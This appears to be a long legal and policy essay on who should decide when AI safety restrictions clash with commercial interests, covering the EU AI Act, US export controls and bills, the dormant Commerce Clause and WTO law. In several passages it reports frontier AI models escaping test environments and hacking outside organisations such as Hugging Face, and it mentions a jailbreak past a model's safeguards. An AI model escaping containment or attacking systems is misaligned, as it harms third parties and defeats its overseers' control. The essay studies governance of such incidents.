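# Who should decide when AI safety and commercial interests conflict

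## What these conflicts are and what it takes to decide one

Governments have begun to adopt safety measures, which restrict artificial intelligence (AI) systems to reduce a risk of harm. These measures range from a duty to test a model before release to an order to take one off the market. The most contested ones concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are at or near the most capable, because restricting one can cost its developer a great deal of money and cut off customers in many countries at once.

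The commercial interest on the other side may belong to the developer, to customers who built their work around the model, or to the developer's home country, which loses exports. A conflict begins when one of them objects, usually on the grounds that the risk does not justify the cost or that the government is using safety as a pretext for protecting its own companies. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) describes AI governance as a set of overlapping initiatives with no central body to resolve disputes. Anyone with a complaint therefore has to find a forum (any body that can hear a dispute, such as a court, tribunal, committee or agency) among institutions that governments mostly built for other purposes.

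### Four kinds of conflict

The most familiar kind of conflict is between a company and a regulator. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and it was the first time the US had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic objected publicly, but it could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. By then one customer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, had gone to court over its teams' loss of access.

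Governments also quarrel with each other over such measures. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from December 2026, cites unnamed people who expect the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, to open formal proceedings against both companies under the EU's AI Act, which allows it to fine them. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information. The proceedings would be between a regulator and two companies, but both companies are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. If Washington takes up the companies' cause, the same dispute moves to a different forum, because a company can sue a regulator in that regulator's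 own courts, while a government will normally complain to the other government or to an international body.

Sometimes two treaties conflict. Kushe and Mugdha note that several regional trade agreements forbid governments to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of market entry. Suppose two countries sign such an agreement and then join a safety treaty under which each must inspect the code of frontier models before sale. An inspector who follows the safety treaty breaks the trade agreement. The countries need a conflict clause, a provision that settles which treaty prevails, and more evidence about the risk can't replace it. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main multilateral trade agreements, have already argued over a similar issue. According to *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a study by WTO staff, one of the organization's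 committees discussed a complaint from March 2022 to June 2023 that the EU's AI Act might give officials access to source code. Current trade agreements contain nothing about safety documents or audits, so it is unclear how much an inspector could ask for before the ban on code disclosure applied.

The last kind of conflict arises inside a single agency with a double mandate, meaning a duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. This conflict can exist without anyone filing a complaint, and outsiders may never see how the agency resolved it. The US Commerce Department comes close to being an example. One of its bureaus runs export controls, while another, the International Trade Administration, explains to American companies how trade agreements can help them. According to HSF Kramer, the White House presents its 2026 scheme for reviewing new models as a balance between American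 leadership in AI and concerns about cybersecurity, so one government is weighing both interests.

### Four tasks in every decision

Deciding one of these conflicts takes four separate tasks. Someone has to find out what the model does, how often, under what conditions, and what damage results. Someone has to set the acceptable level of risk. Someone has to judge whether a cheaper restriction would give the same protection and whether the protection justifies the remaining cost. Finally, someone has to enforce the decision.

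Anthropic's dispute with the US government involved every item on this list. The government believed it had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts, writing that the technique had turned up a small number of minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It also disputed the level of risk, arguing that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for a recall. On the harm a recall would do, it pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who had the model and predicted that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic still complied, because there was no doubt that the directive would be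 enforced.

This account comes from one side, Anthropic, which has a lot of money at stake. It is hard to check against the government's account because the government's letter, as Anthropic describes it, gave no details of the security concern. But the government clearly found the facts, chose the standard, weighed the cost and enforced the order itself, all within hours. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

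One body need not do all four tasks. A testing laboratory could measure how a model behaves, a parliament could set the level of risk the public will bear, a court could do the weighing, and a market authority could carry out the order. Finding facts is technical work on which competent laboratories ought to reach similar answers, while setting the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement on which reasonable countries may differ even with the same evidence. Keeping the tasks separate, at least in thought, makes it harder for a regulator to present a political choice as a laboratory result, or for a company to present a complaint about cost as scientific doubt.

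### The withdrawal case

The withdrawal case, an invented dispute, combines all of these elements. Countries A and B both belong to the WTO. A developer in B sells a frontier model in A. Under A's law, the regulator tests every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. During the tests, the model gets out of its test environment and breaks into outside organisations' computer systems. Country A orders the model off its market.

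B objects that A chose its size threshold to exempt models made in A. The threshold is 100 units of training computation. The withdrawn model took 120 units, but the largest model from A's developers took 95, so no model made in A has ever had to pass the test. A replies that larger models tend to be more capable, that any threshold has to be set somewhere, and that the break-ins happened.

A and B may both be right. The model could be dangerous and the threshold could also be rigged, and proving one wouldn't settle the other. Running the same tests on A's 95-unit model would help a lot, but A doesn't want to run them and B can't order it to. If that model also broke into outside systems, the threshold would look very weak as a safety line. If it didn't, A's defence would be stronger, though B could still say that A had picked the number knowing where its own companies stood.

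The tasks look different in a concrete case. The parties may disagree on the facts, such as whether the model broke out by its own efforts or A's testers left a connection open. To settle the level of risk, they have to ask how many break-ins in a thousand test runs is too many. When the interests are weighed, B can propose a milder measure, such as selling only to vetted customers. The US government allowed roughly this for Mythos 5 on 26 June, before it lifted its order altogether. Enforcement is easy when A wants to force a foreign developer out of its market, but it is much less clear who could force A to let the developer back in if B turned out to be right.

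Small changes to this example produce the other kinds of conflict. If the developer sues in A's courts, the conflict is between a company and a regulator. If A demands the model's source code under a safety treaty after promising B in a trade agreement never to do so, the conflict is between two treaties. If A's regulator is also responsible for developing A's AI industry, the threshold may reflect both its safety and industry mandates.

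The invented case resembles real events. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The real events differ from the invented case in two important ways. The evidence came from the developers' own tests, not from a foreign regulator, and the EU has not ordered any model off its market.

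### What the WTO is and which of its rules apply

B's complaint is about trade, and a safety measure can easily also be a trade measure. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026), an entry in a database of government actions, lists the June order against Anthropic under "International trade", with "Export ban" as the instrument. The obvious place for one government to bring a trade complaint against another is the WTO.

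The WTO dates from 1995 and has 166 members. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sums up its work as conducting negotiations, lowering trade barriers and settling disputes. According to the WTO's own introduction, its rules sometimes support keeping barriers, for example to protect consumers or prevent the spread of disease. Members make new rules by consensus, so they often fail to make any. Their agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, in place since 1998, lapsed in March 2026 because they could not all consent to renew it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

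Disputes at the WTO are, in its own words, "essentially about broken promises". B's case must therefore rest on a promise that A made, and the money its developer lost is not enough by itself. Only member governments can bring a case, so the developer must persuade B to act for it. A panel of three or, rarely, five people from different countries examines the evidence and writes a report on who is right. The parties usually help to choose the panel, and the WTO's director-general appoints it if they cannot agree. The WTO's members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the report unless they all agree to reject it, which is unlikely because the winner would have to agree too. A losing government can still appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal that has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

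The promises B can invoke depend on which trade agreement covers an AI model. Three agreements could apply. As *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) summarises them, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) contains the basic rules for goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) extends trade rules to services. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which covers product rules, standards and testing procedures, fits B's complaint best. It requires a government that makes a technical regulation to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, and B thinks A's threshold breaks this promise. The regulation also may not restrict trade more than its aim requires.

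The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* also divides the four tasks, giving three to governments and one to an outside panel. Governments choose their own aims, and the agreement lists national security and the protection of human health and safety among the legitimate ones. They are to assess the risk using, among other things, "available scientific and technical information", and they enforce their own rules at home. The panel later checks whether the measure fits the aim.

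A would probably answer that the TBT Agreement does not apply, since the withdrawn model is a service. *Trading with Intelligence* leans towards that view and calls the development and use of AI "at its core, a computer service". This would be serious for B, because under the GATS a government owes foreign suppliers equal treatment with domestic ones only in the sectors it has chosen to list in its schedule of commitments. Of the 141 schedules, 84 contain commitments on computer services and only 53 cover the whole sector. B's strongest argument could therefore fail because of a list that A drew up long before frontier models existed. The GATS also lacks rules as detailed as the TBT Agreement's on technical regulations and testing.

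WTO members have debated since 1998 whether software delivered electronically is a good or a service, and they still disagree. A model that customers use over the internet looks much like a service, while a robot containing the same model is plainly a good. A model that customers download and run on their own machines falls between the two. The EU notified its proposed AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, so at least one large member thought the product rules were relevant. A careful lawyer for B would plead all three agreements and let the panel decide which apply.

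### Four qualities in a body that decides

How well a body can decide these conflicts depends mostly on four qualities. Authority is the legal power to decide a dispute and have the decision obeyed. Technical competence is the ability to establish what an AI system does and how dangerous that is. Neutrality means having no stake in who wins. A body has legitimacy when the people bound by its decision believe it has the right to decide, because they authorised it or had a say in the decision.

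A decision-maker can have some of these qualities without the others. In the order against Anthropic, the US government had authority without much legitimacy abroad. The Commerce Department could take two models away from users worldwide in an evening. Earlier that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, and the EU lost it within days because of a decision by a government that Europeans have no vote in. The United Nations, where nearly every government has a seat, had no means of reversing such an order, and its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was scheduled for the week after the order ended. Chatham House, in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), called even a minimum of global AI governance "a non-starter without the US and its powerful AI companies".

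## National regulators and courts as the first to decide

Any conflict over a frontier model starts with a national authority, or in Europe with an EU one, because only these authorities can make a company hand over a model or stop selling it. The EU's AI Act divides the work between national and EU authorities. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks AI systems after they go on sale and can demand documents and impose fines. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models that underlie many of those systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as the only body that can enforce the Act's rules on such models.

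Those rules apply to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act. The strictest requirements apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to matter for the EU as a whole. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities for this group once its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

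### From a request to a withdrawal

The Commission normally starts by requesting information. It can ask for the technical documentation that every developer must keep and for anything else it needs. A developer that ignores the request, or sends incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine for that alone.

If the answers don't settle whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which grants this power, also allows an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the Board, where the member states sit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials ask for the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and every level of access that the developer's own employees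 have. Officials can also make the developer switch off its logging, so that the company can't see which tests they run.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer or has had a contract with one in the past year. A developer can object in writing to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to drop the expert.

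Outsiders can also start the process. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent specialists to a scientific panel. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. At least half the panel plus one must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, but the Act gives foreign governments no such role.

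Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request stronger safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal, a much harsher step, has no such condition. A developer with a systemic-risk model can try to avoid a request by offering commitments, such as selling only to vetted customers, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.

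Lawyers disagree about how much force a "request" has. Barry Scannell of the Irish law firm William Fry told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers stop at fines. Article 93 partly supports this, since a developer that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine, and the article doesn't let officials shut the model off. But under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an initial finding that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

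Scannell's claim therefore seems too strong as a reading of the current rules, though a court could still uphold it. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act, while the Commission adopted the implementing regulation itself. The Act's article on fines provides only for the Commission to set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and a developer could argue that a power to stop sales is neither.

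*Article 101* caps the Commission's fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can impose the fine only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million. If the model brought in €2 billion a year from the EU, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine and keep selling, at least until the next one. The interim order therefore matters a lot, if it survives a legal challenge.

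Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file, but its employees can't.

Review by judges comes last. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 169*. It has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. It can annul other decisions, such as an order to keep a model off the market, but cannot replace them with its own.

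### What the Commission has done since August 2026

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins. The Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor developers (Fortune, 2026). Later that month it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

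On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technologies, convened the scientific panel to discuss the break-ins. On the panel's advice the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It sent each company two requests and had their answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings, which could begin in December or slip to January. After four months the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers and has not fined anyone.

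In remarks quoted in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Commissioner Virkkunen went further, saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should of course not put it on the market. The Act contains no such rule, and it would be a bad one, because it would punish the developers that are most candid about risk.

### Whether the Act covers a test

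The two companies have a serious legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were unreleased when they left their test environment. If the Act is read literally, the Commission may have no case against OpenAI.

There are several arguments against this reading, but none is conclusive. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models did attack real systems. But the Act describes real-world testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, which hardly fits an accident.

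The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, likewise argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally. Under this reading, the Act would cover a company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own code, but it is less clear that it would cover one that was only testing the model.

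Punto Informatico reports a third reading, from a Commission official. The Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but they begin to apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading fits the purpose of the law better than its wording, because a company places a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and nobody supplied these models to Hugging Face.

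The Commission's safest legal basis is probably the developers' own duties. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggest the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when it broke out, since the exemption ends at release.

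Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped to negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told MLex that the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". If the exemption does cover such incidents, Lagodinsky wants the Act changed, because he thinks the danger begins when a capable model exists rather than when customers can buy it. He seems to be right about the danger, since the break-ins happened in testing. The EU's whole scheme, however, depends on the moment of sale. Country A in the withdrawal case does not have this problem, because the developer already sells its model there.

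### Who could block a model in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable law, so the June order against Anthropic rested on export controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that would give the US government a power designed for safety. All three would let the government block a dangerous model and would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. They differ in what information the government would have when deciding whether to block a model.

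The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to make its case first, so an unresolved doubt would presumably count against release. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create evaluations and a blocking power but no binding federal safety standards. The regulator would have to work out largely case by case what makes a model dangerous, and developers could complain that nobody had told them the rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Officials could then rely on what their own evaluators saw, perhaps including the behaviour of unreleased models. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

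A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The department could act before a system caused such harm. The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face.

The choice between these designs would change the withdrawal case a good deal. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, a model that broke out during its tests would probably never reach customers, so A would have nothing to withdraw. If evaluators worked on site, as in the SAFE AI draft, A and B would have less room to dispute whether the testers had left a connection open. Under a law like the FRONTIER Act, they would argue about how many break-ins make a model dangerous.

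### State safety laws and interstate commerce

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and several states, including California, Colorado, Texas and Utah, have already passed rules for AI companies. American judges therefore have to decide when one state's law burdens the rest of the country too much. B wants someone to make a similar decision about A.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state sellers. Under the more lenient test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state sellers alike unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive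 in relation to the putative local benefits".

In *Pike*, Arizona required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes inside the state so that the fruit would carry the state's name. One company packed its melons 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000 to comply. The Court struck down the state's order because Arizona's interest in its reputation for good melons could not justify that expense.

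The Court had difficulty applying this test in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, nearly all of it raised in other states. The producers argued that because cuts from one pig go to many states, farmers would have to rebuild their barns to meet California's rule even for meat sold elsewhere. Frontier models are similar, since a developer that retrains a model to satisfy one state usually changes it for everybody.

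The producers lost by five votes to four. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that judges have no way to weigh a cost in money against a moral benefit. Gorsuch repeated Justice Scalia's comparison of such weighing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Barrett agreed that the burden on the farmers was substantial and would have let their claim go ahead if a court could do the weighing, so her doubt about weighing decided the case. Gorsuch and Thomas, with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, also found that the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the case continue.

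Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts can apply the *Pike* balancing test, so lower courts must keep using it. The benefits of an AI safety law might be easier to weigh than those of a law on the treatment of pigs, because a hacked company can put a dollar figure on the damage. This is much harder when the law guards against a disaster that has never happened, because the estimated benefit is then a guess about the disaster's probability multiplied by a guess about its harm.

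xAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the Grok model, was probably the first AI company to try these arguments. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law requiring AI developers to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI claimed that the law failed the *Pike* test and covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. The second claim looks weak after *Ross*, where all nine justices refused to strike down a state law merely because of its effects elsewhere.

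The federal government joined the case on xAI's side. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, and the department created it on 9 January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* quotes an internal memo that aims for companies to "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". One of the memo's legal grounds is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department reviews state laws and refers to the Task Force those it finds too burdensome. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the Task Force has to persuade a judge to displace a state law, because Congress has not given the executive the power to do so by itself.

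The Justice Department's first AI task force has a thin record so far. In Colorado the department left the commerce argument to xAI and claimed instead that the state's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly by authorising discrimination. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, so a ruling on the burden it placed on interstate commerce now looks unlikely. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). In both cases a company had sued first. In November, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described a second task force, which coordinates the department's criminal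 and civil enforcement involving AI.

### Deciding at home, and the costs abroad

The most important reason to leave these decisions with national authorities is democratic accountability. The people who would live with a risk can vote out a government that misjudges how much of it to accept. Legislators can also change their minds, as Colorado's did.

National authorities can also act quickly. The US government's June order gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and the EU can issue interim orders in emergencies. But they can also be slow, as when the Commission took until late November to collect answers about break-ins that the companies had disclosed in July. A fast decision may also be a poor one; the US government lifted its June order after 18 days.

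Access to the companies may be the hardest advantage to copy. The European Commission can demand a model's weights and source code because it can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer wants to keep selling in Europe. An international body would need its member governments to give it similar powers.

One objection to letting national bodies decide first is that they ignore harm to people abroad. The EU's test for requesting stronger safeguards is whether there is a systemic risk "at Union level", and it doesn't require regulators to consider how a restriction would harm people elsewhere.

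In the withdrawal case, suppose that taking the model off the market saves A €2 billion in damage and costs A's customers €1 billion. A gains €1 billion overall, so its regulator orders the withdrawal. The developer in B loses €4 billion, which leaves the two countries together €3 billion worse off. But if the model would also have done €5 billion of damage in other countries, the withdrawal leaves the world €2 billion better off. A's regulator then made the right decision without counting most of the benefit. A regulator in B, looking mainly at B's own losses, might have left the model on sale.

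The objection applies as much to the developer's home country as to the country that restricts the model. MLex reported that OpenAI's models attacked a German website, and German voters have no say over American regulators.

*Ross* raised the same problem between states, since Californians voted for a rule that farmers elsewhere had to pay for. Those farmers could at least turn to Congress, which represents their states too and can override California. Country B has no equivalent body to turn to, though it can retaliate with tariffs.

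The developer can go to court in A, but it will probably not get far with its main grievance. If A has a system like the EU's, a judge will ask whether the regulator followed the procedure and had evidence, which the break-ins provide. The 100-unit threshold comes from A's law, and the regulator only applied it. A scientific panel like the EU's could help B by alerting the regulator to A's own 95-unit model and asking it to treat that model as equally risky, if the panel were willing to embarrass its own country's industry.

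If A were an American state, the developer would have a stronger case. It could argue that the threshold discriminates against outsiders in practice, although the law never mentions them. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), when it struck down a North Carolina labelling rule that applied to all apples but took away an advantage of Washington's growers. Once discrimination was shown, the state had to prove that no less discriminatory rule would serve its purpose. But this protection applies to state laws, not to federal restrictions on a model under an act of Congress.

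The developer also cannot easily rely on the promises that A made to B in trade agreements. American law bars private companies from challenging a federal measure as a breach of a WTO agreement, and EU judges have refused, with narrow exceptions, to strike down EU laws for that reason. B itself would have to raise the breach, outside A's courts.

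## How trade law tests whether a safety rule is justified

B therefore takes the withdrawal case to the WTO. The panel would first decide which agreement covers the model, and then whether A has breached it. Under the GATT and the GATS, it would consider whether safety justified a breach only after finding one. So B could lose before the panel looked at the test results, and A could lose even if its tests were sound.

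### Whether a model is a good or a service

*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, treats the classification of AI models as a strategic choice that determines which rules apply. B would therefore argue that its model is a good, and A would argue that it is a service.

In *Canada–Periodicals* (1997), the Appellate Body held that one measure can fall under both the GATT and the GATS, with each agreement covering its own part. Ko (2026) writes in *Legal Challenges and Implications of the EU AI Act* that the TBT Agreement might then cover a physical product with AI inside it but not the service attached to it. If A banned a robot that ran on the withdrawn model, B could use the product rules for the robot but would need the GATS for the online service.

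GATS schedules can be hard to apply to AI because many governments wrote theirs in the 1990s, using a United Nations list of services from 1991. The legal scholar Anupam Chander illustrates the problem with an example called "Dr. AI". A foreign company wants to sell an app that checks whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. The target country forbids medical diagnosis without a licence, and since software cannot be licensed, the rule shuts out all AI diagnosis. The country has promised to open its market for data processing but not for medical services, so its obligations depend on which of the two the app counts as.

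The promise on data processing probably doesn't help the company, although it can argue that its app processes data. Under the list's own rules the more specific category prevails, and medical diagnosis is more specific than data processing. The panel in *China–Electronic Payments* (2012) doubted that one can always tell which category is more specific, and instead classified the service in that case as an integrated whole. That approach gives much the same result here, since the app as a whole is a diagnostic service.

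A frontier model is different because the same model can read skin marks, draft contracts and write software. Under the list, a mixed service with no specific category is classified by its "essential character", which for a general-purpose model is probably computing. B should therefore describe its model as a general tool, while A might point out that most of the model's customers use it for, say, legal advice, a sector A never opened.

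If A promised in 1994 to open its market for data processing, it can't easily escape that promise by saying that nobody had frontier models in mind. The Appellate Body held in 2009 that China's promises on the distribution of sound recordings covered electronic distribution too, because generic terms can extend to later technology. According to *The WTO GATS and Gambling Policy*, a page from the American consumer group Public Citizen, US trade officials in a similar dispute over online gambling maintained that they had never intended to make a promise on gambling, but the WTO held them to one anyway.

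A should still check which ways of supplying a service its promise covers, because GATS schedules list them separately. A promise that covers only foreign companies with an office in A would not protect a model that customers in A use on servers in B.

### Whether the threshold discriminates

If the schedule does cover the model, B can rely on two promises. Market access means A may not limit how many suppliers or services enter, even if the limit applies equally to its own companies. National treatment means A may not treat foreign suppliers worse than similar domestic ones.

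In *US–Gambling*, the WTO interpreted market access surprisingly broadly. Antigua, a Caribbean country with a large internet gambling industry, complained about three US federal laws that prohibited taking bets remotely. The laws applied to American and foreign companies alike, but the WTO treated a complete ban as what Public Citizen calls a "quota of zero", which broke the promise of market access. This reading could matter for the EU's AI Act, which bans certain systems, such as those used for social scoring. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines how these bans may conflict with WTO rules.

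A's order is less like a quota because any foreign model above 100 units can enter if it passes the test. A can therefore describe the test as a quality requirement rather than a limit on numbers. B would have a much stronger market-access claim if A had banned every model above the threshold.

National treatment is more promising for B, provided that its model and A's 95-unit model are "like". For services, likeness depends mainly on whether they compete, and these two presumably do. A could reply that customers see a model that breaks into other people's computers as a different kind of service. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, suggest that AI products which undermine fundamental rights or national security may not be "like" products which don't, because consumers treat them differently.

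*EC–Asbestos* (2001), a dispute over France's ban on asbestos, provides some support for this. The Appellate Body declined to find that asbestos and its substitutes were like products, partly because asbestos causes cancer. But France had evidence that the substitutes were less dangerous. A has never tested its own model, so it has no evidence that the two models differ in how dangerous they are.

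The best precedent for B is *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012). In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia. It exempted menthol cigarettes, most of which were made in the United States. The law did not mention where cigarettes were made. Applying the TBT Agreement, the Appellate Body considered whether the ban hurt imports as a group compared with like domestic products, and then whether that harm came entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

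The US lost on the second point. Menthol masks the harshness of tobacco as clove does, so there was no obvious health reason to treat them differently. The government argued that banning menthol would send millions of addicted smokers to hospitals or the black market, but the Appellate Body noted that those smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes.

A would therefore need a reason for choosing 100 units that has nothing to do with who makes the models. It might have a study showing that break-ins become common at around that size, or a draft with the same number written before its own companies had trained any large models. B would look for evidence that the choice did depend on who makes the models, such as minutes of a meeting at which A's developers asked to raise the threshold from 80 to 100.

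The share of foreign models affected also matters. If 19 of the 20 models that B's companies sell in A fall below the threshold, a panel might find that the threshold does little harm to B's models as a group. If most of them exceed it while none of A's do, a panel would find it hard to avoid inferring discrimination.

The TBT Agreement creates another difficulty for A. It covers rules on product characteristics and on production methods related to them. Training computation is part of how a developer makes a model, so A would have to show that it is sufficiently connected to how the model behaves. Rules based directly on test results would not require this step.

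### What "necessary" means

Suppose B proves discrimination. A now needs a justification, and the tests differ between the three agreements.

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than its legitimate aim requires, which depends partly on the harm that could follow if the government missed that aim. Because this is a duty rather than a defence, the complaining country must prove the breach. A rule can fail this test even if it treats everyone alike, since discrimination falls under Article 2.1, the provision at issue in the clove cigarette case.

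Article XX(b) of the GATT excuses a measure that is "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It is a defence, so A has to prove that it applies. Article XIV of the GATS has a matching clause on health but, unlike the GATT, also covers measures necessary to maintain public order. This matters here because the model broke into computers and may not have hurt anybody. To rely on public order, A would have to show a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. A wanted the model to be a service to avoid the product rules, and the services agreement also has the more suitable defence.

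A separate rule, Article 5.1.2 of the TBT Agreement, applies to A's duty to test models. Testing may not be stricter than the importing country needs for "adequate confidence" that products meet its requirements. According to Ko, WTO rulings allow stricter testing when a non-compliant product could do more harm, so a government can test a medical device more strictly than a toy. Ko thinks the EU could break this rule if it demanded a new assessment after every minor update, insisted on training data without errors, or required more access to a developer's model than the assessment needs. Testing for break-ins would be easier to defend, since it measures the harm directly.

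In both the GATT and the GATS, "necessary" means close to indispensable. In its appeal report on *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO set out how a panel should judge necessity, through a process known as weighing and balancing. The panel considers how important the government's aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any alternative that restricts trade less.

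An alternative counts only if it is "reasonably available". It isn't if the government couldn't carry it out, or could do so only at prohibitive cost or with substantial technical difficulties. It must also provide the level of protection the government has chosen.

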